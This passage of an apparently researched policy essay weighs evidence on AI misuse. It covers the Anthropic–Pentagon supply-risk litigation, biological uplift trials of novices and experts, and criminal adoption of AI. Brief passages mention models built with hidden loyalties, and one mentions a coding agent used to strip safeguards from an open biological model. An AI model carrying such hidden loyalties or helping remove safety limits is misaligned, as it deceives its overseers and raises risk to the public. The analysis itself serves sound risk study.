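The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well. But Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the majority reasoned that the department could not keep using an old version indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceit and subversion, not a contractor that openly insists on its terms, and she warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

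On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its central complaint was that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

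The appeals court wrote in April, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass surveillance and autonomous killing had prompted the designation. The department may not have planned either use. It may have objected only to a company setting limits, as any customer might. But Anthropic lost contracts because it treated a lawful government customer as a possible misuser, which gives other suppliers a reason not to do the same.

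The case also shows how two parts of Forethought's advice can conflict. Forethought wants government contracts to forbid help with coups. It also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company can plant a secret loyalty throughout the force. But a government with several suppliers can also drop the one that insists on limits. Forethought expects technically enforced terms to be harder for a leader to remove, whereas Anthropic's limits were written terms with no technical enforcement.

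### How well the replies answer the charge

Unlike terrorists, states have lawful reasons to spy and use force. A company can refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, but refusing all help with drones or intelligence would also weaken countries under attack, such as Ukraine. This is a good reason not to treat all military or intelligence use as misuse. A capability threshold also works badly here, because the same drone can defend a city or suppress a protest.

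However, a use can be lawful and still dangerous, especially where the law is out of date. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalties of most citizens. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect people from AI analysis of the vast amounts of data agencies collect. In an autocracy the law gives even less protection, because the ruler can change it.

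Another reply is that researchers already study these dangers, but call them concentration of power, human rights or structural risk. That work does exist. Two of the three people who wrote Forethought's report on coups also belonged to the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*. But studying the problem under another name doesn't give anyone the authority to act on it. Under the biological and cyber thresholds in company rules, a company doesn't have to do anything if its model turns out to be excellent at identifying dissidents. DeepMind sets structural risks aside because they often need new norms and institutions. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't cover a chief executive who secretly builds a model loyal to himself, which a single company could prevent. The reply mostly just renames the problem, and that won't change until the people who study it can influence whether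 and how a model is released.

A stronger argument is that companies are poorly placed to judge governments, because they aren't elected, want to sell their products, and can't see classified operations. A company that could overrule an elected government would itself be a worrying concentration of power. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the department's wartime needs than to what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

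If companies shouldn't set the limits, legislatures and courts have to. Amodei largely agrees. He supports new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee military AI directly. This answers much of the criticism of companies, but the danger remains if lawmakers do nothing or the executive ignores them.

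The argument doesn't excuse companies from guarding against their own leaders and staff. A company controls who can use an unreleased model, and it can record what those people do with the model and let outsiders check the model's training for hidden loyalties. Anthropic's policy recommends controls on a developer's employees, including its chief executive, and Forethought wants security that would stop even senior executives from accessing a model that lacks safeguards. Companies could do all this without judging any government.

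## The case that the danger is overstated

Critics who want more attention on states, or on governments acting within the law, mostly assume that AI could greatly increase the harm people do. Other researchers doubt this because they think the evidence on biological weapons is thin, making such weapons takes skills a chatbot can't teach, and criminals use AI for more routine tasks than test designers assume. Few of them deny the danger altogether, and several expect it to grow.

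### What a convincing case would need

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) argues that showing an AI model makes biological attacks more likely requires both a sound threat model and a reliable way to test it. A threat model is an account of how the AI would help someone get from a bad intention to a completed attack. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in December 2024 and thought it fell short on both requirements.

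One review first examined the claim that chatbots help people find information and plan an attack, and found four studies of it. In the earliest, from 2023, three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the students were also taking a course at MIT and had already heard experts discuss biological risks. In a later RAND study of 45 people, teams with a chatbot and the internet did not write significantly better plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its model Claude 3, but gave too little detail for outsiders to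 judge the result.

Such results are weak evidence of safety when few people take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 30% succeed with AI. A trial with 25 people in each group would fail to detect that tripling more than half the time. Peppin and colleagues acknowledge the small samples. The studies they reviewed did not establish whether the danger was large or small.

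Peppin and colleagues' other main complaint is that every study assessed only the planning stage, which a larger sample would not fix. None tested whether better information helps someone obtain materials, make an agent and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to do this. Righetti later estimated that 89,000 people could make a virus without AI, so even the baseline is uncertain by a factor of about three.

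They also considered specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold, which might help people design new toxins or pathogens. They found that these tools often worked less well than hoped outside simulations, depended on scarce data and needed skilled users, so any danger came mainly from states and other sophisticated teams. If that is right, there is less reason to worry about small attackers, but it does little to address concerns about well-resourced ones.

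Four of the review's thirteen contributors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which sell AI models and would have to pay for stricter safeguards. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes. The team also wrote that dismissing the risk "would be irresponsible". They recommended studying the whole chain of steps in an attack and paying more attention to models built for biology.

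Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. Bengio and colleagues, who included three members of Peppin's team, describe a trial in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They also report that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers have since run laboratory trials as well. Amazon's experiment, which had mixed results, involved more than five times as many people as OpenAI's.

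Biological design tools have also improved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange describes AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. One differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and some worked better than the best natural ones. This weakens the case that the tools are too brittle to matter. Developers have been slow to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3% had any.

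Even so, the public evidence doesn't connect better test results to a greater chance of a real attack, partly because nobody can legally run the most direct experiment. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about attackers and the obstacles they face is also confidential. This secrecy explains why the public case has gaps, but it also means outsiders have to take some of the warnings on trust.

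### The skill that instructions leave out

The oldest argument for doubt concerns tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argued in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) that the right information and expertise did not guarantee success in the American and Soviet weapons programmes.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* uses a Soviet anthrax weapon as one of its examples. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still took five years to produce it, including three spent adapting the process to local conditions, and scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the factory's staff.

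On this view, AI-generated advice is just another set of instructions, and a beginner can't tell which parts are wrong. Even correct advice needs adjusting to a particular laboratory. Some knowledge is also held by a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Secret programmes find this knowledge especially hard to build because they limit what their members can tell one another. George Mason University (2024) summarises one researcher's further argument that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

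Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also notes that people have made the same prediction since the 1980s. They expected DNA synthesis, and later gene editing, to put biological weapons within the reach of amateurs. That record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, although none of the earlier tools could answer a beginner's questions.

Her history fits some attackers better than others. The Soviet Union wanted weapons in military quantities, and anthrax doesn't pass from person to person. Someone trying to start an epidemic would rely on the disease to spread itself. The difficulty of large-scale production therefore matters less for the attack that Amodei and Righetti fear most, though it matters a great deal for other biological weapons.

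Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply to the argument more directly in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, which they wrote in October with four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience and object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to follow a documented procedure takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They agree that expert judgement is a barrier, but say that the simplest route to serious harm needs only the basic skills.

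Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. If so many people can learn the work without AI, an AI tutor may add less than the warnings suggest. Jia and colleagues leave the question of what AI changes to a later article. Their argument suggests that the underlying danger is larger, but it doesn't show that AI is responsible for much of it. It also implies that other obstacles, such as getting materials, matter more.

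The dispute is mainly about whether the easiest dangerous route requires expert judgement, and answering that publicly would require describing the route. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn from someone already good at it. But even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually make this expertise easier to transfer.

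### How each side reads past attacks

Sceptics most often cite the case of Aum Shinrikyo. Olvera estimates that the sect had about $1 billion, and its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In 1993 it sprayed what it believed was dangerous anthrax from a rooftop in the Kameido district of Tokyo, and nobody was hurt. The strain was harmless, and the sect also made mistakes in preparing and spraying it. Olvera thinks each step might have looked correct on paper, but the specialists had no experience of this particular work. If a rich organisation with trained staff failed, a lone beginner with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

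People who fear AI uplift can draw the opposite lesson from the sect's failure. The sect had money, premises and a motive, which no chatbot can supply, but it lacked someone who could recognise that the work was going wrong. An AI adviser might have filled that gap if the members had asked the right questions and believed the answers. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting on Olvera's essay, blamed the failure on "freakish incompetence" that another group might not repeat. As a counterexample, the reader cited the Rajneeshee sect, which made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by contaminating food, though nobody died.

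The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made seventeen others ill. The FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of specialist training and access to a government laboratory, which supports the doubters' view that expertise and materials matter most. But he also needed no organisation and little money. AI might give more people some of his expertise, but it would not provide access to a laboratory like his.

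Neither Ivins nor Aum Shinrikyo resembles the poor, unskilled loner of public debate. Such people may be missing from the list of past attackers because they lacked the skill, which AI could change, or because hardly any of them wanted to try. The historical record would look much the same in both cases, so it doesn't prove that such a person will never succeed.

### What criminals adopt

The same doubt arises in cyber security, where researchers can at least observe what many criminals do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that testing a model's hacking skill measures only part of the risk, which also depends on how often attackers would use that skill and how much damage they would do with it. Criminals have no reason to adopt AI if it costs more than their existing tools or speeds up a step that wasn't holding back their attacks.

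Phishing was the skeptics' main example. Language models write fluent emails cheaply, which led many people to expect a surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The FBI recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. This suggests that writing emails was not what limited fraudsters. Some may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them.

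Lukošiūtė and Swanda also put 100 realistic technical questions to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90% of them, but were right only 33% to 55% of the time. The researchers judged the danger moderate, because the models mostly sped up known methods for people who already had some technical knowledge. They added that they might worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training. Models have become much better since, so the rating is out of date even if the method is sound.

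Conversations among criminals provide some evidence that the danger is overstated. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) sorted 97,895 discussions from underground forums by computer and read about 3,200 closely. They found that AI saved skilled users time on ordinary programming but helped beginners little, partly because ready-made criminal tools were already easy to find. People claiming to have built one notorious criminal chatbot admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

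The researchers later extended their data to July 2026 and found that forum members began using Claude widely for programming in January. Most used it for the general software work of running a criminal business, and beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. However, they studied forums that anyone can join, so their data largely missed state hackers and closed criminal groups. People with a profitable method also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

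*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly uneven pattern in fraud. It analysed about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum. Members often discussed AI in communities for sharing knowledge, but rarely in those about forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money. The data end in January 2026, just as Hughes and colleagues saw AI use take off, so the pattern may already have changed.

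Recorded use of AI in cyber attacks has grown since early 2025, when Lukošiūtė and Swanda described adoption as low. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers were using AI, including one intrusion in which AI did most of the work. But they could not tell whether AI had made cyber attacks more frequent or more severe overall.

The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report for 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land puts the totals for all online crime at just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion, so AI-related scams made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The FBI acknowledges in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* that the true share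 may be higher, and victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. A first count also can't show how fast the problem is growing. The figures are evidence that criminals use AI, but they don't show that it has transformed crime.

### Everyday harm and rare catastrophe

Some doubters think the focus on catastrophe does harm by drawing attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. In 2023 they found a forum member selling fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. They also cite research on child abuse communities that retrain image models to get around restrictions. According to Bengio and colleagues, such images and AI-assisted scams are well documented, but nobody has good data on how common they are.

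Hughes and colleagues also suspect a commercial motive. Frightening stories make a company's technology look powerful to investors, and can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether warnings of doom are hype before a stock market flotation, or a distraction from AI's use of natural resources and the wealth and power it brings its owners. She guesses that the truth is somewhere in the middle. A commercial motive is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show that a warning is wrong, because a company can also profit from a correct one.

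The main reply is that a rare event can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose one danger kills 100 people every year, and another has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing 10 million. The second kills no one in most decades, but over the long run it averages 10,000 deaths a year, a hundred times as many as the first.

The lack of an AI-assisted epidemic so far is weak reassurance. At Righetti's yearly rate of about 0.15% without AI, the world would have a 98.5% chance of going ten years without an epidemic started by a lone attacker or tiny group. At his rate of 1% with AI, the chance would still be about 90%, so a decade without such an epidemic would hardly help anyone decide which rate was right. There are some hints of interest in biological weapons. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users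 hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, although hiding a location doesn't prove an intention to attack.

The weakness of this reply is that if the imagined death toll is large enough, an attack will outweigh fraud at almost any guessed probability. Even Righetti's estimate of yearly deaths has a very wide range. Peppin and colleagues' two requirements matter most here, because without a tested account of how an attack would happen, the calculation depends on numbers that nobody can check. The possible scale of the harm still justifies better studies and affordable precautions, but it is a weaker reason to neglect harms that are already happening, especially as some safeguards help with both. Hughes and colleagues found that restrictions on mainstream models had made crime and image abuse harder to carry out on a large scale, even though determined people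 got around them.

The criticism about neglect is strongest against rules that define severe harm by what a single incident could cause, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does. In the FBI's report, the average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000. People could lose many billions of dollars to small frauds without fraud counting as a severe risk under such a definition.

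## Biology trials: what AI adds for novices and for experts

Righetti's estimate of the danger from lone attackers assumes that AI would enable an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering graduates to make a virus. Sceptics expect it to help far fewer. People who worry about states and expert teams expect trained biologists to gain more than beginners. Researchers can test how much AI helps each group by asking people to do harmless laboratory work or write a plan, and letting only some of them use AI. They have tested novices this way on a large scale, but the evidence on experts is limited and comes almost entirely from written work.

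### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory test took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of this kind of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

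Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants had a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without human help. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

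Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The researchers had chosen this as their main measure in advance, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
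|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, which the AI group managed about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. The researchers made many such comparisons, so one positive result could be partly luck. Surprisingly, over half of the people without AI succeeded at a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

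Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who drops out at an early step also misses the later ones. Still, the pattern held across all four tasks. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

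Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The heaviest AI users did not do noticeably better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model.

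### What so few successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's has a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

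The trial can still rule out a very large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among the 77 participants with AI would have been about one in a million.

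The trial was much too small to rule out that AI doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

An effect too small for the trial to detect could still matter across a large population. The top of the confidence interval, applied to the internet group's 6.6%, gives a success rate of about 17%, or ten extra people in every hundred. That happens to be the size of the increase that Righetti assumed. The trial doesn't confirm his assumption, because he had a harder virus in mind and the participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials. But it doesn't refute it either. (Righetti was a senior author of the trial.)

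Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it uses many more successes and failures, and I would read it alongside the step-by-step results as evidence of modest help.

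The forecasters drew a similar conclusion. After learning the results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. They evidently saw laboratory skill as important but only one of several obstacles. Virologists had made the least accurate predictions, expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Long laboratory experience may therefore not help people judge how a beginner will do.

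The trial's conditions could make AI look either more or less useful than it would be to an attacker. Participants had free materials and a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to arrange. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Someone with a year might complete steps that most participants failed, and might also learn to use AI better.

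### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some readers of the trial thought novices had failed because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out which explanation was right. They focused on DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group had done slightly worse.

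Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method for joining them before starting the practical part of this task. The choice takes no manual skill, and a model with the right information should be able to make it. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished the task, so most appeared to have received good advice and then failed in the lab work.

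However, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, noticed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed which pieces they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

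Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 therefore had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were. Better advice could have corrected those plans without improving anyone's laboratory skills. But the other 17 had a workable plan and still failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who recognised good advice may have been better at laboratory work too.

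By a rough calculation, better advice might at best have doubled the number of people in the AI group who completed all the core tasks, from four to about eight. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. Four of those 12 went on to complete all the core tasks. If the same third of the 25 had done so, about eight people would have finished, or 11% of the AI group instead of 5%. That is still far below the 27% that forecasters had expected.

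Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they cope much better with badly written questions. Experts' advantage comes partly from knowing what to ask and noticing when an answer is wrong, so novices should start to catch up if they need less of that skill to use the models. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift than the first, although nobody can tell how much more from the models' answers alone. After seeing the 2025 results, but before this reanalysis, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

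### Much larger gains on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the whole task takes place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with AI or without. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

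The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so newer technology doesn't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a novice can complete an on-screen task by copying a correct answer, even without understanding it, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the work. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

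Experts had taken four of the eight tests using the internet but no AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. This doesn't show that the novices had become experts, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices were using models that could often answer better than either group. Zhang and colleagues also did not test experts with AI, so the result doesn't show who gains more from it. If both groups had used AI, the experts' lead over novices might have grown.

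A ratio such as 4.16 also doesn't show how often people got the right answer. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. That would be a serious weakness in an attack with many steps, unless the attacker could test each answer and try again.

Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, even though the models had their usual safeguards. The questions tested knowledge rather than asking for help with a weapon, so a classifier might have been right to allow many of them.

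### Smaller trials and written plans

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had results more favourable to AI, but it had only ten participants, all employees with no laboratory experience. They tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, five using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five using the internet alone. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

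If AI had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one after the first attempt about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap by the end. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can go wrong. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model avoided this mistake, but some of its answers were so long that they slowed people down.

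Other trials have assessed only written plans. In RAND's 2024 exercise, 15 teams made plans, some with a chatbot and some without. Gupta and colleagues report that the difference between the two sets of plans had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear 64% of the time if the chatbot had no effect. The exercise used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

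Gupta and colleagues' own experiment at Amazon, published in July 2026, is much larger. Its biological arm had 139 participants, and the model helped least in this field. Specialists rated its biology instruction as expert quality only 19% of the time, far less often than its chemistry instruction. The specialists' lowest average ratings for the AI-assisted biology plans were a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Nobody carried out the plans, so these figures are informed guesses. They also cover only one model, tested by the company that made it.

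Together, the novice trials suggest that the models of 2025 helped a great deal with answering questions, modestly with laboratory work, and unevenly with planning an attack. This is less help than the strongest warnings implied. But the reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect newer models to help more, and no published laboratory trial on the scale of Active Site's has tested them yet.

### What trained biologists gain

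The evidence on experts comes mostly from AI companies. OpenAI's early test of GPT-4, one of the studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed, is unusual because it included both students and biologists with doctorates. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' plans by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and it also improved completeness more for the experts. The test is only weak evidence that experts gain more, because these gains were not statistically significant and the experts had a research version of the model that answered dangerous questions more directly than the students' version.

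More recent results appear in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored almost twice as high on a virus-related planning task with the model as with the internet alone. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a statistically significant gain for such experts, from 0.37 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and they were written exercises, so they show that experts can plan better with AI but not that they can do better laboratory work.

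The novice and expert trials used tasks and scoring too different to settle who benefits more from AI, but they do show that the answer can depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues' novices improved about fourfold, which was a gain of only about 12 percentage points on the commentary's figures. The experts who used Mythos Preview improved by a factor of about 1.7, a gain of 27 percentage points. The gain in percentage points is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks might succeed, because it can be multiplied by the number of people who would try.

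A small 2025 experiment by Kevin Esvelt suggests why experts may not automatically benefit from AI. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a biological threat that was not yet public knowledge. Ten used an AI model and two used only web search, and the AI users did no better. Yet the same model produced correct reasoning when someone who already understood the threat guided it. The sample is too small to show much about the average expert, but the result suggests that the relevant expertise can be very specific, and that a doctorate in biology may not be enough.

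*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign in their trial that prior experience changed the effect of AI. But all their participants were relative beginners, and the researchers could test for this on only one task, so they could easily have missed a difference.

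### Design software and automated laboratories

AI might help experts most with work that novices would not attempt, such as designing new proteins or deciding which experiment to do next. Standard uplift trials barely test such work. Most of the evidence shows what AI can do by itself or in a well-equipped laboratory, without comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

In February 2026, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, learned from the results and tried again. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% reduction in the cost of producing a protein. This kind of help goes to organisations with money and equipment, since a novice at home could not have used the system. There was no comparison team of scientists working on the same problem without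 GPT-5, so the model's share of the saving is unknown.

AI is less reliable at choosing experiments when the problem is more open-ended. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked the agents to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The agents understood earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. An expert could supply that hint, but a novice probably couldn't. This is some of the best evidence that experts will benefit first, although the study tested no human users.

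General models are also taking over some of the work of specialised biological tools. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether models could predict the next building block in little-studied proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open specialist model tested. It could also make these predictions for proteins first published after its training ended, so it had not simply memorised them. However, *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that general models rely on memory for the related task of predicting a protein's shape. If so, they may be less useful for designs unlike anything in nature, which would add most to what experts can do.

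The categories of novice and expert are also harder to apply when an AI agent can operate or modify these tools. Righetti and colleagues describe a case in which one of them, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to weaken the safeguards of an open biological model. She did it in a weekend, whereas a specialist had earlier needed several weeks. The comparison overstates how much time the agent saved, because she could draw on published material that the specialist had lacked. There was no control group, and the modified model was less capable than others already available to the public. Still, a trial that recruited her as a biology novice would not have accounted for her knowledge of AI, which was the skill that mattered.

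Ordinary knowledge tests are becoming less useful for tracking how much AI helps novices and experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that models have recently improved mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real dangers. Experts would be most likely to need help with these tasks. But it is still unknown whether they can turn this progress into results, because no published controlled trial seems to have compared trained biologists with and without AI in the laboratory.

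### A trial that could settle the comparison

To find out who gains more from AI, researchers would have to test people with different levels of training in the same trial. One group could have no biology training, another a relevant degree, and a third years of laboratory experience. Within each group, a random half would use AI. Everyone would do harmless tasks with the same equipment, and all the AI users would have the same models. Researchers would then compare the gain from AI in each group.

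The choice of tasks could easily determine whether novices or experts appear to gain more from AI. Experts would have no room to improve on tasks they could already complete without AI, and novices would show no gain on tasks too hard for them even with it. A fair trial would need tasks across the whole range of difficulty, including some that experts usually fail. It would also need to record time and cost, because AI might help an expert mainly by making the work faster.

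Such a trial would need about 320 people with AI and 320 without, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%. Showing that one group gained more than another would take even more people. Researchers would need fewer if they measured progress at each step or had each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, but few institutions could recruit hundreds of experienced virologists in any case.

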